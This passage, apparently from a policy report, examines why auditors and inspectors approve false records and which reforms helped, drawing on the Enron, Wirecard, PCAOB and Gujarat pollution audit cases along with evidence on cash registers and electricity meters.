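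The agency concluded that it had partly chosen which businesses to inspect by how easy they were to inspect. Restaurants received 55% of the visits that tested use of the register, but in the random survey they left out 8.6% of purchases, compared with 14.5% for hairdressers. An inspector can watch many customers in a busy restaurant without attracting attention, which is much harder in a hairdresser's with one chair.

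The rules did work against one form of cheating. Before 2010, manufacturers whose registers lacked functions for fraud were at a disadvantage in the market, but the agency found that demand for such functions had since practically disappeared. The agency does not itself test the registers that manufacturers declare compliant (Swedish Tax Agency's *Cash registers*), but an accredited body must check each register every year (Fiscal Requirements' *Obligatory technical check-up of cash registers in Sweden*).

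Other countries have seen larger gains. *Can ICTs increase tax compliance*, a study of electronic sales machines in Ethiopia, found that income tax rose by at least 12% and VAT by 48%. But firms also reported higher costs, which the machines did not record, and this offset part of the increase in their taxable profit. In a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Casey and Castro conclude that such devices achieve little without a wider strategy against evasion.

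Steenbergen (2017) proposes such a strategy for Rwanda. Auditors would establish a firm's true sales pattern, and software would then flag firms whose reported sales departed from it. Each flag would automatically trigger a visit from a "mystery shopper", an inspector posing as a customer, to check whether the firm issued a receipt.

### Electricity meters

Electricity companies have long put seals on their meters, and meter readers check the seals when they visit. A smart meter reports its readings remotely and can send an alarm when someone opens it. The company usually manages the keys that protect these messages.

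Smart meters help most when the company also measures the supply to the whole street. Comparing that supply with the meter readings would expose the bypassed circuit in the household example. Suppose the street's transformer delivers 1,000 kWh in a day and the 50 meters it supplies record 900 kWh. If the cables normally lose 40 kWh, the other 60 kWh of the gap is unexplained. The company still has to work out which house is responsible, but hourly readings can make the search much narrower.

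Comparing bills before and after a company installs smart meters is a poor way to measure theft. Old mechanical meters often run slow, so replacing them raises recorded consumption even among honest customers. Installers also visit every house and may remove illegal connections. To separate these effects, researchers would need to install new meters on randomly chosen streets and compare unexplained losses there with those on the other streets.

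The economists Kelsey Jack and Grant Smith studied more than 4,000 customers in Cape Town whom the city switched to prepaid electricity meters in random order. The customers' electricity use fell by about 14%. The city sold less but recovered more of what they owed, at lower cost. The trial concerned unpaid bills, so it is only indirect evidence about theft.

In 2010, the FBI warned of suspected large-scale tampering with smart meters in Puerto Rico. It believed that former employees of the manufacturer and employees of the utility were altering meters for money. Seals do little to stop tampering by the staff who apply them. In *Nuclear Safeguards and Security*, Johnston, Warner and colleagues urge organisations to recognise the threat from insiders and to have people attack their systems as an adversary would.

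### The conditions for success

Seals and signatures have worked best when the outsider relying on them also controlled the keys, seals or reference copies, as the IAEA does. In road haulage, the haulier doesn't control the cryptographic keys but does pay the workshop that attaches the physical seals, so the instrument is less secure than the data it produces.

The protected record also has to be checked against something else. Nuclear inspectors can weigh the material, Swedish officials can count customers, and an electricity company can measure the supply to a street. Without such a check, cheats can leave the device alone and still falsify the record by using another driver's card or not registering a sale. The check must also cover activity the operator has not declared, which is why the IAEA needed wider access after inspectors discovered Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme.

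Inspectors need enough time and training to use the evidence, and operators should not be able to predict inspections. The Swedish experience suggests that a firm may comply when it first expects an inspection and stop once it learns that inspections are rare. The rules should penalize a broken seal or missing data without requiring proof of intent, as the American chimney rules do for missing hours.

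## Why do auditors approve false accounts, and which reforms helped?

A listed company chooses and pays its auditor, much as a haulier chooses and pays the workshop that calibrates its tachographs. The auditor tests a sample of entries in the accounts against evidence such as bank confirmations and contracts, then signs an opinion. An unqualified opinion means the auditor has no reservations. Shareholders and lenders rely on the opinion but never see the work behind it.

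Several pressures can lead an auditor to serve the client instead of the people who rely on the audit, which is known as capture. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein pointed out in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (1997) that the organisations auditors examine also hire, pay and sometimes fire them. Auditors who sell the same client consulting work have more to lose, because a dispute over the accounts can cost them both sources of income. After years of working with the same finance department, an auditor may come to trust its staff as colleagues, and some auditors later take jobs there.

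Price competition can lead auditors to skip checks even when they feel no loyalty to the client. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, call audit assurance "essentially a credence good", meaning that outside investors can't easily judge its quality even afterwards. A thorough audit might take 400 hours and a superficial one 150, but both end in the same signature, so a client that only wants the signature will prefer the cheaper audit. In May 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US listed companies, barred the accounting firm BF Borgers from auditing them. The SEC found that the firm had disregarded auditing standards in work used for more than 1,500 company filings, and that staff had copied old audit papers and changed the dates.

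### Bias that auditors don't notice

Bazerman and co-authors argue that auditors' bias is mostly unconscious. People more easily find arguments for the conclusion they want, and those arguments stay in mind when they later try to be neutral. Auditors are especially prone to this bias because the client proposes the figures and the auditor only has to accept them.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether auditors' judgments depend on who hires them. They gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors imagined that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the rest that they worked for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. Their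 own valuations also leaned towards the company, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The auditors in this experiment had reason to be on their guard, because they had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after the Enron scandal, and had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". But the cases were hypothetical and had no agreed right answer. The experiment therefore shows that a role shifts judgement, but not how often auditors approve plainly false accounts.

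In a second experiment, 112 members of the public negotiated the sale of an invented company in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. A panel of eight professors had valued the company at $14 million. Each agent also gave the researchers a private valuation and earned extra money if it was close to the panel's. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the panel's valuation.

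How the agents were paid made no significant difference to these private valuations. Some received a fixed fee, some a share of the client's result, and some the chance of future business. A third experiment varied how well agents knew their clients and also found no significant effect. Both experiments had only 56 agents, spread over six groups, so they could easily have missed effects of payment or familiarity. They do show that acting for one side is enough to bias people who have been offered money to be accurate.

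This challenges the model in which a firm decides whether to cheat by comparing its gain with the expected penalty. Moore and colleagues argue that harsher penalties do little to correct a bias that people don't know they have. According to a summary by the accounting professor Martin, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore expected the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US reform passed after Enron, to leave the bias unchanged, and thought that disclosing conflicts of interest might make it worse. They wanted auditors to work under fixed-term contracts that the client could not end early. A later experiment with factory auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat went further by changing who chose and paid them.

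Unconscious bias is a most persuasive explanation where the rules leave room for judgement, as in valuing a brand. It explains less about a false bank balance, because the money either exists or doesn't, though bias could still affect how much proof an auditor asks for.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, a Houston energy trader, went bankrupt in December 2001. It had been hiding debts and inflating its profits, partly through partnerships that its finance chief ran and that it left out of its accounts. Weeks before the collapse, it admitted that it should have included some of them, which cut its reported profits since 1997 by $586 million. Its auditor, Andersen, had approved the accounts throughout.

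In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work, together less than 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion. If we value the firm at just one year's revenue, keeping Enron for another year was worthwhile only if it added less than a 0.6% risk of destroying the firm. But the partners who made the decisions had different interests from the firm as a whole. Enron accounted for about 27% of the audit fees that the Houston office earned from listed companies, and losing it would have damaged those partners' careers.

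Some people at Andersen saw the danger in auditing Enron. In February 2001 senior partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and decided to do so. One wrote afterwards that its fees could reach $100 million a year. Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting specialist, had objected to some of Enron's methods, and the firm removed him from Enron matters in March 2001 after Enron complained. Unconscious bias may explain why the Houston partners believed in their client, but the firm removed Bass deliberately.

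As regulators began to investigate in the autumn of 2001, Andersen staff destroyed large numbers of Enron documents. In June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice, a charge that concerned the shredding rather than the audits. Andersen, which had employed about 85,000 people worldwide, stopped auditing listed companies that August. The US Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge's instructions to the jury had been too loose, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

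### Wirecard and EY

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after it emerged that €1.9 billion was missing from trust accounts in Asia, according to Söller's *Wirecard-Prozess*. (Some reports put the sum at €1.7 billion.) EY had approved Wirecard's accounts every year until it refused to sign those for 2019. The prosecution says that most of the Asian business that supposedly earned the money was invented. cash.ch's *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* reports that the insolvency administrator, Michael Jaffé, has found no trace of the cash.

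A trustee supposedly held the money in bank accounts on Wirecard's behalf, so the auditor could get its evidence from a party that Wirecard dealt with instead of from the bank. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that for several years EY had not asked the Singapore bank to confirm the balances directly, and had relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. Singapore prosecutors charged a director of the trustee firm that year with falsifying letters that confirmed the balances. By then the money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines. When EY asked them to confirm the balances for the 2019 accounts, both said that Wirecard was not a customer and that the documents were false.

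EY had doubts about Wirecard much earlier. In March 2017 it told Wirecard's finance chief that the company had not properly documented some of its 2015 and 2016 revenue. At the end of the month it threatened to qualify its opinion, but a few days later it approved the accounts without reservation (FINANCE's *EY muss Einsicht in Wirecard-Akten gewähren*). Wirecard may have produced the missing evidence in those few days, or EY may have given way. Jaffé went to court to find out, and in November 2022 judges in Stuttgart ordered EY to open its files to him. EY said it would appeal.

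Germany's audit regulator announced in April 2023 that it was fining EY €500,000 and barring it for two years from accepting new audits of listed companies and other firms of public interest. It also fined five EY auditors between €23,000 and €300,000 each. EY could keep its existing clients.

The claims for damages are far larger. nachrichten.at's *Wirecard-Aktionäre* reports 8,500 shareholder suits and another 19,000 registered claimants, with claims totalling up to €8.5 billion. Jaffé is suing EY separately for €1.5 billion. He alleges that EY knowingly breached its duties as auditor, and that a proper audit would have exposed the fraud early (GEA, *Wirecard-Insolvenzverwalter fordert 1,5 Mrd. Euro von EY*, 2023). No court has yet upheld that allegation.

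In October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice rejected the appeals of 1,076 shareholders and the model claimant, whose case was meant to settle the common questions for everyone, and confirmed that they could not pursue EY in this joint case. The case covers only false information given to the capital market, and the Bavarian court had reasoned that Wirecard's managers, not EY, had published the accounts and the audit opinion, as dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Skandal* explains. Shareholders can still sue EY individually. In Schirp Schmidt-Morsbach's *Anlegerklagen in Sachen Wirecard* (2026), the model claimant's lawyers welcomed this as a faster route and noted that the law gives registered claimants three months to file their own suits.

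The same lawyers acknowledge that the court considers EY liable to shareholders only for intentional and immoral harm, but they believe the evidence meets that standard. If Bazerman and colleagues are right about unconscious bias, the standard is hard to meet because a captured auditor may sincerely have believed the client.

The criminal trial of Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, is nearly over. He says that his colleague Jan Marsalek, who fled in 2020, deceived him and stole the money. One of his two co-defendants has confessed. The court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, though finanzen.at's *Wirecard* (2026) warns that the date may slip.

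### Credit ratings that the borrower pays for

Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors once paid for these ratings by subscription, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. An issuer that dislikes its rating can take its next bond to another agency, just as a company can change its auditor.

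The accounting researchers John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie used the gap between the two dates to test the effect of the change, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds in the 1970s. While Standard & Poor's still charged investors, its ratings were lower on average than Moody's. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated in bonds with larger expected fees or lower quality, where the agency had the strongest incentive to give higher ratings.

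Using Moody's as a benchmark helps rule out economy-wide changes, which would have affected both agencies. The higher ratings weren't necessarily less accurate, since Standard & Poor's could have been too strict before. But a general correction of that strictness would not obviously have favoured the bonds with the highest fees.

After credit rating agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that failed in the 2008 financial crisis, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign a rating agency to each new security of this kind. The final 2010 law only required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC did not adopt it.

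### Public inspection of auditors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of US listed companies. Auditors had previously reviewed one another. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. A levy on listed companies provides most of its funding, so no company directly pays for the inspection of its own auditor.

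Gipper and colleagues measured how strongly share prices react when a company's profits differ from analysts' forecasts. Investors should react more to the same surprise if they trust the figures more. Inspections began at different times for different auditors, so the researchers could compare clients of auditors already under the new regime with other companies. The reaction grew by almost 20% after the regime took effect, so a surprise that had moved a share price by 1% would now move it by about 1.2%.

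Other parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act could have produced the same result. To address this, the researchers looked at clients of small auditors, whose first inspections were spread over three years and barely overlapped with the other rules. They again found a stronger reaction. However, they measured investors' confidence, which can be mistaken, and did not count the cost of the inspections.

DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, compared audit firms that received many criticisms from inspectors of their work on internal controls with firms that received few, for the financial years 2010 to 2013. Internal controls are the procedures that stop errors and fraud from reaching the accounts, such as requiring two people to approve a payment. An auditor who finds a serious weakness in them must issue an adverse opinion. The chance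 that a client would receive an adverse opinion rose from 2.0% at firms near the bottom of the range of criticisms to 5.2% at firms near the top.

Two other results make it less likely that auditors simply became quicker to criticise clients to please the inspectors. The extra adverse opinions went to companies whose accounts turned out to contain serious errors, and the large firms' fees rose, which suggests that they did more work. But the PCAOB does not pick audits for inspection at random, and none of its criticisms in the sample showed that an auditor had missed an actual weakness. They concerned inadequate testing or poor evaluation of problems the auditor had already found.

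Some foreign governments do not let the PCAOB inspect local auditors, even those with clients listed in the US. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive, reported more control weaknesses and allowed less manipulation of profits. The two groups had shown no observable difference before the inspection regime began. This evidence is only suggestive, because countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways that changed over the same years. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, found that foreign auditors' work also improved for clients with no US listing, which is consistent with a change in the auditors' general habits.

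The best counter-evidence comes from inspections that auditors can predict. Large audit firms also inspect their own partners' work, and Aobdia and Petacchi, in *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?*, found that partners could foresee when an inspection would come and which audit it would cover. Their teams concentrated effort on that audit. The published version, *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, adds that effort returned to its old level after a good rating but rose on the client's later audits after a bad one. American cities responded similarly to air monitors that ran only one day in six.

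KPMG staff obtained confidential lists of the audits due for PCAOB inspection from current and former PCAOB employees. The firm then reviewed those audits before the inspectors came. KPMG admitted the facts and paid the SEC $50 million in 2019.

Inspection has not made deficient audits rare. PCAOB inspectors reported that 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion in at least one respect, and 39% in 2024. They choose riskier audits, so the share among all audits is probably lower. Clients don't seem to care much about bad inspection reports. DeFond and Lennox cite earlier research in which US auditors lost little business after receiving one.

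### Rotating firms and partners

Auditor rotation is meant to break long ties between auditors and clients and bring in someone new to look at the accounts. An auditor who knows that another will follow also has less to gain by protecting the client. But a new auditor has to learn how the company works and may miss things at first.

Italy has for decades required listed companies to change audit firms every nine years. Mara Cameran and colleagues found that outgoing auditors there charged about 7% more than usual in their last year. New auditors charged 16% less than usual in their first year, although they worked 17% more hours, and later recovered the discount through higher fees. The quality of reported profits was lower in a new auditor's first three years than afterwards. These results may understate the rule's benefit, because knowing that a successor would take over could have made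 every auditor more honest, and Italy had no exempt listed companies to compare them with.

Companies can get around auditor rotation rules. When Parmalat, an Italian dairy company, had to replace Grant Thornton in 1999, it hired Deloitte for the group's accounts but kept Grant Thornton for some of its offshore subsidiaries. One of these subsidiaries claimed to have €3.95 billion in a Bank of America account, and Grant Thornton accepted a letter that appeared to confirm it. In December 2003 the bank said the letter was a forgery, and Parmalat collapsed. Wirecard failed over a similar false balance 17 years later. In both cases, a new audit firm would have solved the problem only if it had contacted the bank through a channel the client didn't control.

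The European Union adopted rotation anyway. Since 2016 it has required listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms after ten years, though countries can allow longer terms if a company puts the audit out to tender or hires two auditors. Germany abolished those extensions in 2021 in response to Wirecard.

Changing the partner in charge of an audit is cheaper than changing the firm, because the firm keeps its knowledge of the client. The United States requires a change of partner every five years. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang used unusual data from China on the corrections that auditors made to clients' draft accounts before publication. Corrections were more frequent in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the successor's first year. The departing partner may have been careful because a colleague was about to see the files.

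By contrast, Gipper, Leuz and Luzi Hail used PCAOB data on US audits and found no evidence that quality declined the longer a partner stayed, and little evidence that a new partner improved it. Their measures, such as later corrections to published accounts, are cruder than the Chinese measures and may miss small improvements. American audit firms also prepare carefully for a change of partner, which reduces both its disadvantages and its benefits.

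### Banning consulting

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act stopped auditors from selling their listed clients most kinds of consulting, including bookkeeping and the design of financial systems. They may still give tax advice if the client's audit committee approves. The EU bans more services and caps fees for the remaining non-audit services at 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years.

Since 2001, American companies have had to disclose what they pay their auditors for non-audit services. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson found that companies which bought more of these services were more likely to narrowly meet analysts' forecasts and made larger discretionary adjustments to their profits. When Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew repeated the analysis but controlled for companies' performance differently, most of the association with adjustments disappeared.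 William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz found no clear link between fees for designing financial systems and later corrections to the accounts, but companies that bought more tax advice from their auditors had fewer corrections.

These studies compare companies that chose how much consulting to buy. A troubled company may need both more advice and more flattering accounts, which would create a link even if consulting fees did not influence the auditor. Fees already paid may also be the wrong measure, since the prospect of future sales should give an auditor more reason to be lenient. Monika Causholli and colleagues found that, before the Act, audit quality was lower at clients that went on to buy more non-audit services from the auditor. They found no such link after the Act. This is the best evidence that the ban helped, but the PCAOB started work at about the same time and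 may explain some of the change.

Andersen's consulting fees at Enron were only slightly larger than its audit fee of $25 million a year. A ban on consulting for audit clients would have roughly halved the income the firm stood to lose, but the audit fee alone would still have given the Houston partners a reason to keep Enron happy.

### Joint audits and shared responsibility

In a joint audit, two firms sign one opinion. If each has a 40% chance of flagging a false figure, and they check it independently, the chance that at least one flags it is 64% (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). In practice, the firms divide the work to save money, so only one may test a given figure in detail. Each may also rely on the other to be thorough.

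France has for decades required groups with consolidated accounts to have joint audits, in which two firms audit the same accounts. Jere Francis, Chrystelle Richard and Ann Vanstraelen found that French companies with two Big Four auditors made fewer adjustments that raised their profits than companies with one or none. These companies chose their auditors, so those with nothing to hide may have preferred the larger firms. Denmark dropped its requirement in 2005, and Cédric Lesage and colleagues compared companies that kept two auditors with those that went down to one. Joint audits cost more, and the researchers found no improvement in the quality of the accounts. The Danish companies were mostly small and chose whether to keep a second auditor, so neither study can separate the effect of the auditors from differences between the companies that chose them.

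Britain considered joint audits after Carillion, a construction and outsourcing group, went bankrupt in January 2018. KPMG had audited it for 19 years and approved its accounts less than a year earlier. In 2019 the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, recommended that most of the 350 largest listed companies have two auditors, including at least one from outside the Big Four. It also wanted the Big Four to run their audit and consulting businesses separately. The firms had largely done this by 2024 at the request of the Financial Reporting Council, the audit regulator. Joint audits needed a new law, and ministers replaced the proposal with a weaker one that would give smaller firms a share of the work.

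### The retreat in 2025 and 2026

The British government promised a draft audit reform bill in July 2024 that would have replaced the Financial Reporting Council with a regulator that had stronger legal powers, including powers over directors. Ministers did not publish the draft in 2025, and in January 2026 they dropped the bill, mainly to spare companies the cost.

In the United States, Republicans in the House of Representatives voted in 2025 to abolish the PCAOB and move its work to the SEC. The plan failed in the Senate on procedural grounds, but the board's chair, Erica Williams, left that July at the SEC's request. The SEC (2026) then cut the board's budget by 9.4% to $362.1 million. A week later, it appointed Jim Logothetis, who had spent forty years at EY, as the board's chairman. His auditing experience is useful for the job, but it also means that a regulator meant to counter auditor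 capture is led by someone who spent his career at one of the firms it inspects.

Logothetis wants inspectors to look less at individual audits and more at each firm's own system of quality control (Vien, *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*). The SEC approved amended rules on those systems on 2 November 2026. In June the PCAOB had proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their systems (Corso (2026), *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). Checking systems makes sense because a systematic fault could affect thousands of audits. But the improvements that DeFond and Lennox measured followed criticism of individual audits, and a quality-control system is a set of records that the auditor produces. Without enough repeated checks on real audits, inspectors will have trouble telling whether the system works.

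The SEC also proposed in May 2026 to exempt smaller listed companies from having an auditor check their internal controls. Mondaq's *The New SEC Agenda* reports that about 80% of listed companies would qualify. Those companies would still have audited accounts, but they would no longer need the check that DeFond and Lennox found had improved.

Enforcement may be moving in the other direction. The SEC is setting up its own group to investigate auditors, and Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group* reports that it will focus on fundamental failures instead of second-guessing auditors' judgements. That focus would suit a case like BF Borgers better than one where the auditor was too ready to believe the client. The SEC can also act in public, whereas the law keeps PCAOB cases confidential until they end. The SEC's chief accountant said in March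 that audit firms try to "slow roll" such cases so the public learns of them only years later (National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026)).

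## What happens when the audited firm no longer picks and pays the auditor?

The accounting reforms left listed companies paying their own auditors. Between 2009 and 2011, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. They sent randomly chosen auditors to half the factories, paid the auditors from a common fund and had other experts repeat some of the measurements (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They knew of no existing market in which the audited party did not hire the auditor directly.

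### Gujarat's audit market before the experiment

In 1995 farmers took Gujarat's government to court for letting factories dump waste into the Kharicut irrigation canal. In response, the High Court ordered the factories most likely to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit, in addition to inspections by the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff were supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, sample the plant's wastewater and chimney gas, and report the results to the board.

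The scheme had strong safeguards on paper. An audit team needed four people with suitable degrees, and the board had to recertify it every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could serve the same plant for only three years in a row, a much shorter limit than the rotation rules set for auditors of company accounts. If the board found an auditor's reports inaccurate, it could withdraw the audit firm's certificate and declare its reports for other plants void.

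The prices suggest that many auditors were not doing the work. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), and plants outside the reform later reported paying 24,000 on average. Three visits to a textile plant and laboratory analysis of the samples cost about 40,000 rupees. An auditor who charged half that presumably skipped some of the readings and made up the numbers.

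The safeguards did little about this because the plant still chose the auditor. A lenient firm that had to give up a client after three years could use its reputation for leniency to find another. The researchers found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, which suggests that not every plant wanted the cheapest report. But the board considered the audits too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them, so an auditor that invented readings had little reason to fear losing its certificate.

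Manufacturers went to court to end the audits, arguing that the board did nothing with them. In 2010 the High Court ruled against the manufacturers and, according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016), told the board to ensure that the data "does not collect dust in the archives of the office".

### How the experiment worked

The researchers worked with the board in Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Their sample was all 473 small and medium-sized plants there that had to submit audits from private firms. About nine in ten were textile plants. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old system as a control group.

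The new rules had four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers allocated auditors to plants at random, and the plant had to accept the one it was given.
- **Pay.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
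- **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, an auditor's fee depended on how closely its readings matched the back-checks.

Even if each plant has only a 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who files false readings at many plants will probably have at least one of them checked. With ten such plants, the probability is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰), assuming the back-checks are independent.

Pollution changes from day to day, so even an honest auditor's reading will differ from a back-check made ten days later. The accuracy score allowed for this by averaging many comparisons. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated

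gap = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings

Suppose an auditor reports 140 milligrams of particles per cubic metre, the back-check finds 250, and the standard deviation is 100. The gap is −1.1 standard deviations. The researchers averaged the gaps for six water measures, did the same for three air pollutants, and then averaged the two results. An honest auditor's high and low errors mostly cancel out in this average, but an auditor who favours its clients has mostly negative gaps, so its average is below zero.

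The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. This made bribery expensive. An auditor with ten plants that fell from the top group to the bottom would lose 175,000 rupees, more than seven times the usual price of an audit, so a single plant that wanted a report false enough to cause that fall would have to offer at least that much.

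### Readings just below the limit

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges back-check a sample of control plants to compare reported and actual pollution under the old system. The researchers did not warn the auditors or use the results to set anyone's pay.

The table shows the results for particles in chimney gas, which had a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and for all pollutants together. The figures for all pollutants are approximate because they combine several estimates from the researchers' statistical analysis.

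| Share of readings | Control plants | Treated plants |
|---|---|---|
| Particles at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particles at 75–100% of the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All pollutants within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

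At control plants, nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were in the narrow band just below the limit, while the back-checks were widely spread, with 59% above the limit. Honest readings can also bunch below a limit, because a plant may spend only as much on filters as it needs to pass, or a regulator friendly to industry may set the limit at a level that most plants can just meet. But in either case the back-checks would have bunched there too.

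The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. Auditors had no reason to hide low pollution, but measuring it costs money, and they could report a standard figure just under the limit for free. Such a figure is also less conspicuous than an implausibly low one.

The plants themselves may have caused some of the false compliance. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could have run its filters harder that day, much as Southern Water's staff stopped the flow when a sampler was due. An honest auditor would then have reported a lower reading than the unannounced back-check found. Cleaning up for visits doesn't explain the bunching well, though, since a plant doing so would have little reason to aim for a result just under the limit.

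Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Auditors in the control group reported readings that averaged 0.30 standard deviations below the back-checks, and the reform closed about 70% of that gap. Some under-reporting remained, since auditors under the new rules still reported far more particle readings just below the limit than the back-checks found.

The 29% figure may not hold exactly for the whole market. The researchers chose control plants for back-checks partly to include audit firms that also worked under the new rules, and those firms may have been better or worse than the rest. Also, about 30% of plants in each group filed no audit in a given year. When the researchers gave more weight to the filers that most resembled the missing plants, the effect on false compliance hardly changed.

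### The same audit firms under two sets of rules

Auditors volunteered for the new scheme, and more wanted to join than it had room for. If more honest or better-equipped firms were more likely to volunteer, the improvement might come from differences between auditors rather than from the scheme. The researchers could test this because some firms audited plants in the scheme and also worked for control plants that had hired them in the usual way. Nine of 42 firms did so in the first year, and 15 of 34 in the second.

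These audit firms reported differently depending on who had chosen and paid them. When the researchers compared each audit firm only with itself, a reading at a treated plant was 18 percentage points less likely to be reported as within the limit. The difference across all audit firms was 15 points, so the results do not depend on better firms joining the scheme.

The comparison also helps rule out a lack of money as the main cause of false reports, because an audit firm could have spent some of the higher fees on proper readings for its other clients. Duflo and colleagues conclude that the audit firms responded to the incentives attached to each audit.

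The within-firm evidence from back-checks is less certain because there are fewer of them. The estimated improvement in accuracy is 0.15 standard deviations, and an estimate at least that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time if there were no real effect. A firm with several teams might also have sent its more careful staff to the treated plants, though that would itself be a response to the new rules.

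Bazerman and colleagues worried that accountants cannot be impartial about a client who pays them. This result partly addresses that worry, since auditors in Gujarat became much more accurate once the client stopped paying them. But an auditor who reports a reading without taking one knows that the report is false, so the experiment is better evidence about deliberate falsification than about unconscious bias.

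### Did the plants pollute less?

Six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution at treated plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the study, reports a 28% fall. Nearly all of the reduction came from water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The estimated fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

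The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Many plants were so far over the limit that they could cut pollution a lot and still break the law. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of how much oxygen wastewater uses up as it decays, the limit was 30 milligrams per litre. Plants that discharged without further treatment averaged 191, so a plant at that average could halve its pollution and still be at about three times the limit.

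The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. The two groups hardly differed across the cleanest three-quarters of readings, but at the 95th percentile, pollution was more than half a standard deviation lower in the treatment group. A few control plants with extremely high readings account for some of the average effect. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They thought the extreme readings were genuine because the same plants had past violations and other very dirty samples.

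These plants had the most to fear from an honest audit because the board punished extreme pollution far more often. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% when pollution exceeded ten times the limit. About one plant in ten had lost its utilities in the year before the experiment. If the board had ignored bad reports, more accurate auditing would probably have changed the readings without reducing pollution.

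The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits, mainly from less pollution. They stress that these figures depend on strong assumptions, including one about how much harm the pollution does.

### Which part of the reform worked?

Every treated plant got the whole package, because a sample of 473 plants was too small to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who faces no back-checks can take a higher fee and still invent the readings. Back-checks have less effect if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would continue to bring in clients. Random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the work.

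Some evidence suggests that accuracy pay helped on its own. Reported pollution at treated plants fell from season to season in 2009, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, when accuracy pay began. The plants are unlikely to have become dirtier that suddenly, so auditors had probably still been under-reporting in 2009. But the researchers also reassigned auditors at that point, more firms joined the scheme, and each auditor had by then seen how its first-year readings scored. Any of these changes could have contributed to the jump.

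The back-checks may also have improved reporting by themselves. Audit firms that had recently had a control plant back-checked reported more accurately at their other control plants, although the researchers had announced no checks there. Firms may have realised that someone could check any of their work. This finding is tentative and comes from a single season.

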